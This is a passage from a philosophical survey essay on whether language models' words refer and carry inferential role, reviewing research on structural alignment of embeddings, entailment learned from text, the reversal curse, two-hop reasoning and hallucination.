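If we claim only that *some* relation among things matches the model's structure, we claim little more than that there are enough things, because we can define the relation to fit. Putnam's swap of Sydney and Canberra also depends on this freedom to redefine relations.

*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) replies that the objection works only against someone who makes this minimal claim. If we specify the relation in advance, the match can fail. For example, if the relation has to be difference in weight, the furniture doesn't match the vectors.

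Søgaard points out that the distance between vectors is fixed in advance, since researchers use a standard measure based on the angle between them. But this fixes only one side of the match, and the furniture trick works by changing the other side, using an invented relation among the things. To block it, we also have to specify that relation, for example as how different two colours look to people. A match with colours is then a real discovery about the model. However, researchers chose to compare the vectors with colours. For the match to give "red" its reference, something other than their choice has to favour colour over the invented relation.

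Søgaard also requires the relations in a world model to be interpretable, which excludes the invented one. If "interpretable" means that the relation is objectively natural, this is Lewis's reply to Putnam. If it means only that we can recognise the relation, it relies on our ability to think about colours. Either way, the requirement leaves too many candidates, because temperature, weight and age are all ordinary quantities and a row of evenly spaced vectors could match any of them. Søgaard adds that models match the world only partially, but this makes the objection harder to answer, because partial matches are easier to find.

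Shea requires the system to use the correspondence. A driver with a road map expects a short drive between two towns that are close together on paper. The driver responds to distances on the map, and distances between the towns matter to the journey. Shea calls such a correspondence *exploitable*. To give the map's marks content, the correspondence must also explain the driver's success directly, rather than through some other correspondence. This gives a principled reason to ignore the furniture, since nobody succeeds by relying on the invented relation.

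Søgaard argues that language models meet these conditions. They use directions between vectors to draw analogies, for instance by using the direction from one country to its capital to find the capital of another. He also cites studies in which models performed better when their structure was closer to that of other languages or databases. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that content shouldn't depend on what counts as a direct explanation, because that depends partly on which explanation we find simplest. She prefers to appeal to the system's function.

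Appealing to use answers Newman's objection much better than appealing to a fixed distance measure, but it may not give a base model's words the right reference. A base model succeeds by predicting text, and colours affect that text only through the people who wrote it. A match between the model's colour vectors and the way people use colour words therefore explains its success more directly than a match between the vectors and colours. The colours would matter more for a model that had to sort paint, but then its task would help determine what its vectors are about, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from selection.

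### Experiments that start from known pairs

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested the colour example on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early models trained on text. They used data from 51 people who had named 330 colour samples, and placed the samples in a colour space where distance reflects how different two colours look. For the 18 most common colour words, they compared the similarities among the words' vectors with the similarities among the colours. They measured the match with a rank correlation, where 1 means that the two sets of similarities have the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated.

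When the words appeared in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached a correlation of about 0.25. The correlation was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours, so text contains some information about how colours look. "Violet" was correctly close to "purple" and "lavender" and far from "olive" and "black", but the order within such groups didn't match reliably. There are about 6.4 quadrillion ways to assign 18 words to 18 colours, and with a correlation of 0.25, many of them almost certainly fit better than the right one. The experiment shows that the right assignment fits better than chance, but it doesn't show that the structure singles it out.

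Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear map from the vectors to positions in the colour space. On colour samples left out of training, the proportion of variation it explained was about 0.75 higher than for a map trained on shuffled colours. A map from simple counts of which words occur near each other did almost as well, with a gap of about 0.7. But the maps learned from many examples of which words go with which colours.

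Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used a similar method in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024). They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of events. The probes also worked for names left out of their training. Such a probe might place Sydney on Australia's east coast without having been trained on Sydney's location. This is good evidence that the model had organised places roughly as a map does, but the probe used the coordinates of other places to learn which directions in the activations stood for north and east.

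In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave language models prompts containing example grids written as text, each with a marked square and a direction word such as "left". They then tested whether the models could apply direction words to new grids. In some tests, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole scheme, so that every word had a new direction but the relations among the words stayed the same. The largest GPT-3 model handled rotated words much better than words assigned at random, so it had apparently learned how direction words are related. But those relations fit the rotated scheme as well as the ordinary one, and the model needed the examples to tell which scheme was in use.

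In all three of these mapping experiments, someone who already knew what the words referred to supplied part of the connection. In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Eichholtz makes a related objection to Søgaard's proposal for matching a language model's vectors with an image model's. Eichholtz argues that the alignment methods introduce "semantic contamination", so the system doesn't learn reference from them. The worry is clearest when the method uses labelled pairs, because a person who labels a photograph of a dog "dog" has already made the connection that the experiment was supposed to explain.

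### Matching without pairs

Several newer methods find a match without labelled pairs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between models that turn a whole passage into a single vector. They trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million passages. The translator maps vectors from both models into a shared space and out again. Its training rewards translations that another network can't distinguish from the target model's real vectors, that yield the original vectors when translated back, and that preserve the similarities among passages.

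The researchers then tested whether a passage's translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same passage than to any of the other 8,191 vectors in the batch. For passages like those in training, this was true 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the models. On medical records, the rate fell to 1 per cent for some pairs of models. These results show that models trained separately can develop very similar structures, but each match is between two representations of text.

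Søgaard's argument from translation has the same limitation. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by matching the vectors of two languages, without using any example translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only inferential relations. But "dog" and the German "Hund" have similar inferential roles, and matching those roles could produce the dictionary even if neither word referred to anything.

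Pictures are a better test. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, showed that it was often possible to match image and language vectors without pairs, but in small or simplified settings. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, extended this to large collections of individual pictures and captions. Their method sorts the pictures into 30 groups and the captions into 30 groups, then pairs the groups so that the similarities among the picture groups resemble those among the caption groups. From this rough start, it looks for a map W and a matching π that make

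Σᵢ (xᵢW) · y_π(i)

as large as possible, where xᵢ is the vector of a picture and y_π(i) is the vector of the caption matched with it. W can rotate or reflect the picture vectors but can't change the distances among them. The method alternates between finding the best matching for the current W and the best W for the current matching.

The researchers measured the share of captions that were closer to a picture than its true caption. This share averaged 0.154 over 21 combinations of models, where chance is 0.5, so about 154 of 1,000 captions would typically rank ahead of the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million labelled pairs, scored 0.0006. When the captions used for fitting came from a different collection than the pictures, the share rose only to 0.236. The matches captured the type of scene and the broad kind of object but often missed the details.

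This kind of matching is unreliable with individual models. In *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026), Yin, Mao and colleagues ran the same 21 combinations five times each, and 68 of the 105 attempts failed by their standard. They then pooled the vectors of all the image models and, separately, of all the text models before matching them. Pooling needs no labelled pairs because every image model processes the same pictures and every text model the same captions. None of the pooled attempts failed, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010.

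These results are a good answer to the objection about contamination by labelled pairs, because they show that structure alone can connect captions about dogs with pictures of dogs. But the researchers still helped somewhat by choosing collections in which the text describes visible scenes. Schnaus and colleagues note that much web text doesn't. The method is like the person with Carnap's map, who knows that the lines stand for railways and only has to find the stations.

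Yin and colleagues also found that a match can score highly while connecting pictures to the wrong captions. They detected failed matches without labelled pairs by checking whether other combinations of models supported the same connections. Such agreement is evidence that a match is right, but it doesn't make the match right. We can call a high-scoring match wrong because we already have another standard for what the captions are about. If the best structural fit determined reference, the best-fitting match could not be wrong, and "dog" would refer to whatever kind of thing fitted best, even if that was horses.

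### Do image and language models converge?

Structure could do more to fix reference if better models agreed more closely. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do. As image and language models grow, they increasingly agree about which items are similar, and the researchers suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As part of the evidence, the researchers took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and, for each one, compared the ten nearest pictures in an image model with the ten nearest captions in a language model.

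In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with larger collections. For one pair of models, the overlap between the two sets of ten was 0.135 with 1,024 items but only 0.008 with 15 million. Models of the same kind still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of one car may be the only other car. In a large one, the nearest neighbour in the image model can be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make. The overlap stayed stable when the comparison used the nearest one per cent of each collection instead. The two kinds of model therefore group items into similar broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions helped, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

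Some of the apparent convergence was also an artefact of measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score as more similar by chance, because they have longer vectors and more layers to compare. They corrected for this by shuffling which caption went with which picture and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse test.

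They also found that the newest language models no longer followed the upward trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's general knowledge and its agreement with an image model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. So the trend hasn't disappeared, but even with good captions, the overlap between image and language models was only a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two image models or two language models.

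This structure is enough to distinguish dogs from cars, but referring to a particular city requires much more. Pictures may not provide it, since a photograph of Canberra doesn't show that it is the capital. Text contains far more that distinguishes Canberra from Sydney, but matching that text with more text brings back the problem with the bilingual dictionary.

Even perfect agreement between two models wouldn't settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* applies a problem Fodor raised. Suppose a state becomes active when a dog is in view, but also when a horse is in view in poor light. The state could represent dogs, which would make its response to the horse an error, or it could represent anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse, which would make both responses correct. If two models share this state, their agreement doesn't tell us which description is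 right.

### What weak reference concedes

Søgaard claims good evidence for weak reference, meaning reference to another representation of the world, but not for strong reference to the world itself. He thinks weak reference deserves attention because people, too, know things only through representations.

Weak reference makes a sentence true or false only relative to another representation, which may itself be wrong. If a model's "Sydney" and "capital" refer only to entries in a database, then "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false relative to a database that lists Canberra, but it would be true relative to one that mistakenly listed Sydney. People do depend on their senses and on one another to find out about Canberra, but when they say that it is inland, they are talking about the city, not their representation of it.

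Weak reference could lead to strong reference if the other representation were already connected with the world. A photograph is of Sydney Harbour because light from the harbour reached the camera. A model whose word matched the photograph might share that connection, but it would come from the camera rather than the resemblance. Eichholtz argues more generally that structural resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that a system needs the right history and norms.

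The earlier examples support both of Eichholtz's points. Luke refers to Peano even though his only belief about Peano is wrong, so reference doesn't require much of a match. And Twin Earth has a city arranged exactly like Sydney, so even a perfect match couldn't determine which of the two cities a word refers to. Søgaard can accept this for names, because his combined view is that structure naturally fixes the reference of colour words, while names more naturally get theirs from chains of communication.

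On Rhee's account, structure instead lets a model use reference that people have already established. People's dealings with the world leave patterns in what they write, and training turns these patterns into relations among vectors. On this view, the arrangement of the vectors has to keep what people wrote about Sydney connected with the city's name and separate from what they wrote about Canberra, but it doesn't have to single out Sydney on its own.

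## How much inferential role models learn from text

Conceptual role theorists and inferentialists can credit language models with meaning only if the models learn inferential roles from text, but pretraining trains them only to predict the next token. Some computer scientists have tried to prove that text contains enough information for a model to learn these roles. Others have tested whether models make the inferences that the roles require.

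### Learning from assertions

Bender and Koller accepted that a collection of code might partly ground a model if it included tests stating what programs should output. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from such tests. Programmers mostly write tests that pass, so a test that two expressions are equal is good evidence that they are. Some English sentences give similar evidence, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", from which a reader learns that two descriptions apply to one cat.

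In their mathematical version, the learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets the right answer. After a finite number of questions, it must represent each expression in a way that shows, without further questions, which expressions are equal in which contexts. The researchers call this *emulation*.

Emulation is possible if each expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic, where "2+6" is always 8. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order. To represent an expression, it goes down the list to the first string with the same value and uses that string's position. The search always ends, because the expression itself is somewhere on the list. Two expressions then have the same representation if and only if they have the same value.

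The learner now knows that "2+6", "4+4" and "8" belong together, so it has recovered part of the expressions' inferential role. But it represents all three as just a position in a list, which has no special connection with the number eight.

English words like "it" change their value with the context, and Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation can be impossible in languages with such words. Suppose "it" stands for a secret number, which might be infinite, and the learner has to work out when sentences like "Ten is less than it" are true. The learner tries ten, a thousand and a million, and the sentence is true each time. The number could be infinite, or it could be a million and one. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and whatever it concludes will be wrong for one of these possibilities.

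This standard is very strict, since a single mistake about an enormous number counts as failure. If the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can quickly find the secret one by repeatedly halving the range. A person with the same evidence would also fail the unlimited test, so failing it doesn't show that text leaves out something people know. Merrill and colleagues expect a similar result for natural language but say they haven't proved one.

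### A trace of entailment

Writers' choices of what to write next may reveal which sentences they think follow from others, even though writers don't answer a learner's questions. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", so someone who has just written the first has little reason to add the second. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers generally give as much information as the conversation needs and no more.

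Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this into a theorem. They assume that a writer with beliefs w produces a text z with probability

p(z | w) ∝ exp(α I(z; w) − c(z)),

where I is how much the text tells the reader about w, c is its cost, such as its length, and α is how much weight the writer gives to being informative. A sentence that the reader could already infer adds no information, so only its cost affects how likely it is. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x$) the probability that it consists of x alone. Then x entails y if and only if

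p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The right-hand side compares repeating y with stopping after y, and repeating y never gives the reader new information. If adding y after x is just as rare, relative to stopping after x, then y gives the reader no new information there either.

These invented counts from a large collection of texts show how the test works:

| Text | x then y, compared with x alone | y twice, compared with y alone | Does x entail y? |
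|---|---|---|---|
| "I have two cats. I have a cat." | 3/300 = 0.01 | 4/400 = 0.01 | Yes |
| "I have a cat. I have two cats." | 20/400 = 0.05 | 3/300 = 0.01 | No |
| "I have two cats. I have a dog." | 30/300 = 0.10 | 5/500 = 0.01 | No |

The test needs only the counts and gets the direction of entailment right. According to a later erratum, the test can wrongly report an entailment between rare sentences that nearly contradict each other.

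Estimating probabilities by counting how often sentences occur is impractical for all but the shortest sentences. Four-word sentences would need an estimated 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and ten-word sentences about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of texts that nobody has written, but training does little to make its estimate of p(yy), the probability of sentence y followed by itself, accurate, because people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Still, in an artificial language with three possible worlds and seven basic sentences, a very simple language model separated entailed pairs from others better than chance, and better than counting did.

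They also prove more generally that text probabilities are enough, in principle, to recover any relation of meaning between sentences, as long as languages that differ in that relation also differ in the probability of some text. This condition is weak, so the result is a good reason to think that inferential role can be learned from text. But it doesn't show that truth conditions can be. The theorem assumes that sentences already express sets of possible worlds, and the entailment test recovers only which sets contain which others. English and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English\* have exactly the same entailments, so a learner could recover them all without knowing which of the two languages it was reading.

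### What people write after their reasons

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that people had labelled for entailment. The models' probabilities predicted the labels well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one expected, since a sentence was *more* likely to come next if the previous one entailed it.

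To find out why, the researchers checked six-sentence passages from several kinds of text for cases where the first five sentences entailed the sixth. They found this in 0.24 per cent of the passages from Wikipedia and 1.88 per cent of those from a collection of news articles. They estimated that writers who always avoided redundancy would write such a sentence less than once in 10,000 sentences. About 44 per cent of the entailed sentences repeated an earlier point, and 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. For example, one Wikipedia article gives reasons for thinking that the extinct animal *Glaucosaurus* doesn't belong to one group, and then concludes that it probably belongs to another.

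The researchers think the test may give reversed results because of how writers explain things. A good explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, so a writer who has given the reasons often goes on to state what follows from them. Writers also repeat themselves in case the reader missed something, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because a version of the test that cancels out such repetition was still reversed. The account based on explanations is incomplete, since the original test worked better than the reversed one for sentences with "and" and "or". The models may also have misjudged some of the probabilities.

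People put their conclusions next to their reasons, which is encouraging for an inferentialist because it gives a learner more evidence than their omission of the obvious does. However, the researchers needed labelled pairs to discover that the test worked in reverse. A model trained only on text has no labels, so it would have to use other evidence, such as the word "therefore", to work out which sentences that often occur together are related by entailment. Models that were better at predicting text generally had probabilities that better predicted the labels in the broad collections, which suggests that models do learn to do this to some extent.

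### Following from and being true

Whether a sentence follows from another is a separate question from whether it is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues found that the models of the time often confused the two questions, in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023). They asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether one sentence entailed another, and separately whether the second sentence was true, false or unknown. They then randomly changed the first sentence but kept its names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't.

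After this change the right answer was almost always "no". But the models were about twice as likely to say "yes" if they had judged the second sentence to be true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). The researchers call this *attestation bias*, because the models seemed to rely on having seen the conclusion in their training text. A model with this bias might accept "Canberra has a lake, so Canberra is the capital."

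A bias towards sentences it recognises can make a model look better at inference than it is. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that only recognises the second sentence will get this right. It will also label "Google owns YouTube" as entailing "Google bought YouTube", which is wrong because a company can own something it built. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85 on pairs where the bias gave the right answer and 11 on pairs where it gave the wrong one. Replacing the names with other common names preserved the entailments, but GPT-3.5 then recognised 55 per cent of them, down from 92 per cent.

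These models are long out of date. People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call *belief bias*. They are more inclined to reject a valid syllogism when its conclusion is unbelievable, as in "All capitals are on the coast; Canberra is a capital; so Canberra is on the coast." *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes several studies that found belief bias in language models too. In one, models choosing among possible conclusions preferred the plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises.

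Researchers still treat the problem as a live one. SemEval, a regular competition for language-processing systems, devoted a task to it in 2026. The main dataset, as *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes it, has 960 syllogisms, balanced so that valid and invalid arguments are equally often believable. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)).

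The *content effect* (CE) is the average of two accuracy gaps, one between valid and invalid arguments and the other between plausible and implausible ones. A system that ignores content keeps its full accuracy. FregeLogic adds a formal verifier to language models, partly because of evidence that beliefs interfere with models' reasoning.

But learning from text doesn't always produce this bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that recent models were very good at judging logical form and worse at judging whether an argument was plausible, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

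Adding premises never invalidates a valid syllogism, but it can undermine a material inference. If we infer that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, we have to withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether language models revise their conclusions correctly in such cases. GPT-5.1, now about a year old, was strongly biased towards its earlier conclusions. Its odds of updating correctly were nearly 900 times higher when the new information fitted what it had already concluded than when it didn't. Gemma-4-MoE showed no measurable bias on similar problems, and the bias almost disappeared in Qwen3-32B when it reasoned at length before answering.

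### Facts that run one way

A model can also draw on facts it learned in training when the prompt contains no premises. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but correctly named the celebrity when given the parent 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son. Models that the researchers fine-tuned on invented facts about fictional people also failed to reverse them. They named this failure the *reversal curse*.

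The reversal curse concerns a relation R and its inverse R⁻¹, such as "is the mother of" and "is the child of". A model learns that A has R to B, but can't supply A when given B and R⁻¹. People often describe the curse as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A", but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this is misleading, because "A dog is an animal" doesn't support "An animal is a dog". Brandom's material inference about Berkeley and Pittsburgh goes from a relation to its inverse in the same way.

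The cause may lie in the training procedure. When a model learns to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", her name isn't yet in the text it is predicting from. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) mentions the proposal that training therefore changes what the model does with his name but not with hers. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained only on the forward relation does not favor the right answer to the reversed question over wrong ones.

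The same models can reverse a fact if it is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models made-up facts either in a prompt or through fine-tuning. The models sometimes generalised better from the prompt. Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers added to the training data inferences that a model had drawn from the facts in its prompt. This suggests that the models could already make these inferences, but that fine-tuning on a fact didn't make them do so.

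### Joining facts learned separately

Training sometimes leads a model to a conclusion that nobody wrote down. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name. The model could then say that the unknown city was Paris, and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. The code name gained its role, and arguably its reference, from its relations to other cities, but only because the model already had names for those cities.

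Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found a much simpler inference that models couldn't make. They invented 693 sets of facts like "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models on them, including GPT-4o. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included questions that combined the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 sets. The models had learned the separate facts, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They did well if they could first write out that Russ's spouse is Hay.

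The failure depends heavily on how a model learned the facts, although this work's earlier title, *The Two-Hop Curse*, suggests a more general problem. The models could combine two new facts from the same training document or the same prompt, and could often combine a new fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often identify the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

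There is also some theory behind the failure. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves that a simplified model that learns to go from A to B and from B to C in separate training examples doesn't thereby learn to go directly from A to C. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces failures on unfamiliar second steps to a mismatch between layers. The lower layers correctly identify the entity that links the two facts, but the upper layers have mainly learned to turn such entities into outputs.

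Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied fine-tuning that replaces a fact a model already had. Suppose a model learns that a woman has become a citizen of Japan. It can say so, but if someone asks for the head of state of her country, it may name her old country's. To answer correctly, the model needs a representation of Japan in its middle layers when it processes the words "her country". Shi found that fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to produce the word "Japan" and leaves those layers much as they were. Inserting the right representation there roughly doubled one model's accuracy, from between 0.21 and 0.28 to about 0.55.

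Shi then trained models to form that representation themselves. On questions of this kind, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.54 when combining facts it already knew. The models were small, but the result matters for any theory that identifies meaning with inferential role, because after ordinary fine-tuning a model could state the new fact almost every time, but the fact had very little influence on what else it inferred. A model's ability to produce a sentence is therefore poor evidence that the sentence has the inferential role it should.

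Language models can now combine facts from their original training without writing out the steps, and larger models are much better at it. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step questions right, while the older Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports another large improvement, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

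Models can also fail when the text they are given contains the facts they need. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models could infer "Socrates is mortal" from two premises but tended to guess when the prompt also included irrelevant ones. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), newly trained models had to follow one link in a text to find a birth year. Most did little better than the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Only those with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 per cent, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added background text.

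### Defining a word and using it

To master a word's role, a speaker has to be able to apply the word as well as define it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. In one example, GPT-4o explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. Across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, the models gave correct definitions about 94 per cent of the time but did much worse when they had to recognise, produce or edit examples.

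The researchers compare this kind of understanding to a Potemkin village, a row of fake house fronts. They argue, in part, that people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways, so someone who gets a few exam questions about a concept right will usually get the others right too. This is why we can use a few questions to judge whether a person understands the concept. If models misunderstand concepts in different ways, we learn much less from their answers to the same questions.

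Having only text to learn from doesn't excuse the models' mistakes with concepts from game theory, whose applications people can describe fully in words. A defender of the models could call rhyme an unfair example, because it depends on sound, which a text-only model has to learn about from spelling and from what people write about it. The models in this study are now old, so its figures are weak evidence about current ones. Its method is still useful to an inferentialist, because it tests whether the inferences a model states in a definition are the ones it makes when it uses the word.

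### Proofs that a program checks

Results in mathematics are strong evidence that models do more than recognise familiar conclusions. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its models, of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Attestation bias can't explain this result. Mathematicians had often stated the conjecture, but accepting it because it was familiar wouldn't have given a model a proof, and the program checks whether each step follows, however well known its conclusion is.

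A checked proof is excellent evidence that its conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions, but it is weaker evidence about the habits of the models that found it, because they may have tried and discarded many invalid steps. Still, we also judge mathematicians by their finished proofs, and finding a proof this difficult requires great skill at telling what follows from what.

Skill at proving theorems in Lean may not carry over to words like "capital" and "cat". Lean's rules are explicit, and the definitions in a proof state everything that the proof may use, but no such list exists for these words. A valid mathematical proof also remains valid when we add premises, whereas we have to withdraw "Tweety flies" when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. A model could therefore prove a hard theorem and still fail to withdraw "Tweety flies" when it should.

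### Which inferences an inferentialist needs

The experiments test three different abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

| What the model does | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Infers from a text in view | Names Pfeiffer's son when the prompt says who Cruise's mother is | Usually good, but distracting premises and earlier conclusions can interfere |
| Infers from stored facts without writing anything | Names Pfeiffer's son with no help | Depends on how the model learned the facts; much better in recent large models |
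| Writes out its reasoning | States that Russ's spouse is Hay, then gives Hay's birthplace | Good, including for facts that the model can't combine silently |

Conceptual role theorists have the most reason to care about stored facts, because they hold that a thought gets its content from its place among the thinker's other thoughts. If a model has learned that Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer but can't infer that Pfeiffer's son is Cruise, the stored fact lacks part, but not all, of the role that the same belief has in most people. People have similar gaps. Many can recite the alphabet but struggle to say which letter comes before Q. A role theorist who accepts degrees of similarity in meaning, as Block does, can say that the model's state is somewhat like ours.

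Brandom's account requires less from silent inference. It holds speakers to consequences they have never thought of, so a model's sentence can have a consequence that the model hasn't drawn. The account depends more on how a speaker like Ann responds when Ben points out the consequence. By then she has both sentences in front of her, and the account doesn't forbid her to take her time or reason in writing. It therefore most needs a model to be able to draw inferences from text in front of it, with written reasoning where necessary.

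He still needs some stored facts, because Ben may also ask Ann for her reasons, and she has to find them herself. Writing out steps helps a model find reasons only if it can produce the first step. It can write "Russ's spouse is Hay" because it learned the fact in that direction. If it has to start from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it may have nothing to write until it happens to produce "Tom Cruise".

The results on revision are more worrying for an inferentialist than the reversal curse. If Ben tells Ann that the federal parliament meets in Canberra, she has to give up her claim about Sydney or explain how it could still be true. In the tests of default reasoning, GPT-5.1 had the conflicting information in its context, but its earlier conclusion still interfered. The improvement in Qwen3-32B suggests that the model has the ability to revise but fails to use it, and that a model's immediate answer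 may not reliably show the roles its sentences can play when it reasons.

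## Whether sound inference brings true statements

A valid inference carries truth from premises to conclusion, but it doesn't supply true premises. The more someone reasons from the mistaken belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the more false conclusions they reach. Even a language model that had mastered the inferential role of every sentence would reach more false conclusions the more it reasoned from a false premise.

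A model can also give a true answer to one question and an answer incompatible with it to another. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37 to 71 per cent of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not". A model that answers "Madrid" to both questions is right about Spain's capital, but its answer lacks part of its inferential role, which is to rule out that Madrid is not the capital.

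### Letters and birthdays

Reasoning can correct some factual errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Better inference was enough here because the answer follows from the question.

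Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A model can have learned to infer everything that follows from a birthday, such as the person's age on a given day, and still have no premise from which to infer the birthday itself. The researchers call such facts *arbitrary*. In their mathematical analysis, the right answer to each question is chosen at random, independently of the others, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help.

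Models get Australia's capital right because so many people have written it down. For the same reason, they seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that predicts text well generally can't avoid subjects on which it lacks the relevant facts. They compare generating statements with the apparently easier task of classifying a given statement as valid or not.

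Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and let p̂(x) be the probability that the model generates x. Half of the items in the classification test come from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume contains no errors. The other half are random errors from E. To turn the model into a classifier, they count x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|. If c is the classifier's error rate, the probability that the model generates an error is at least

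2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and their share of the training text.

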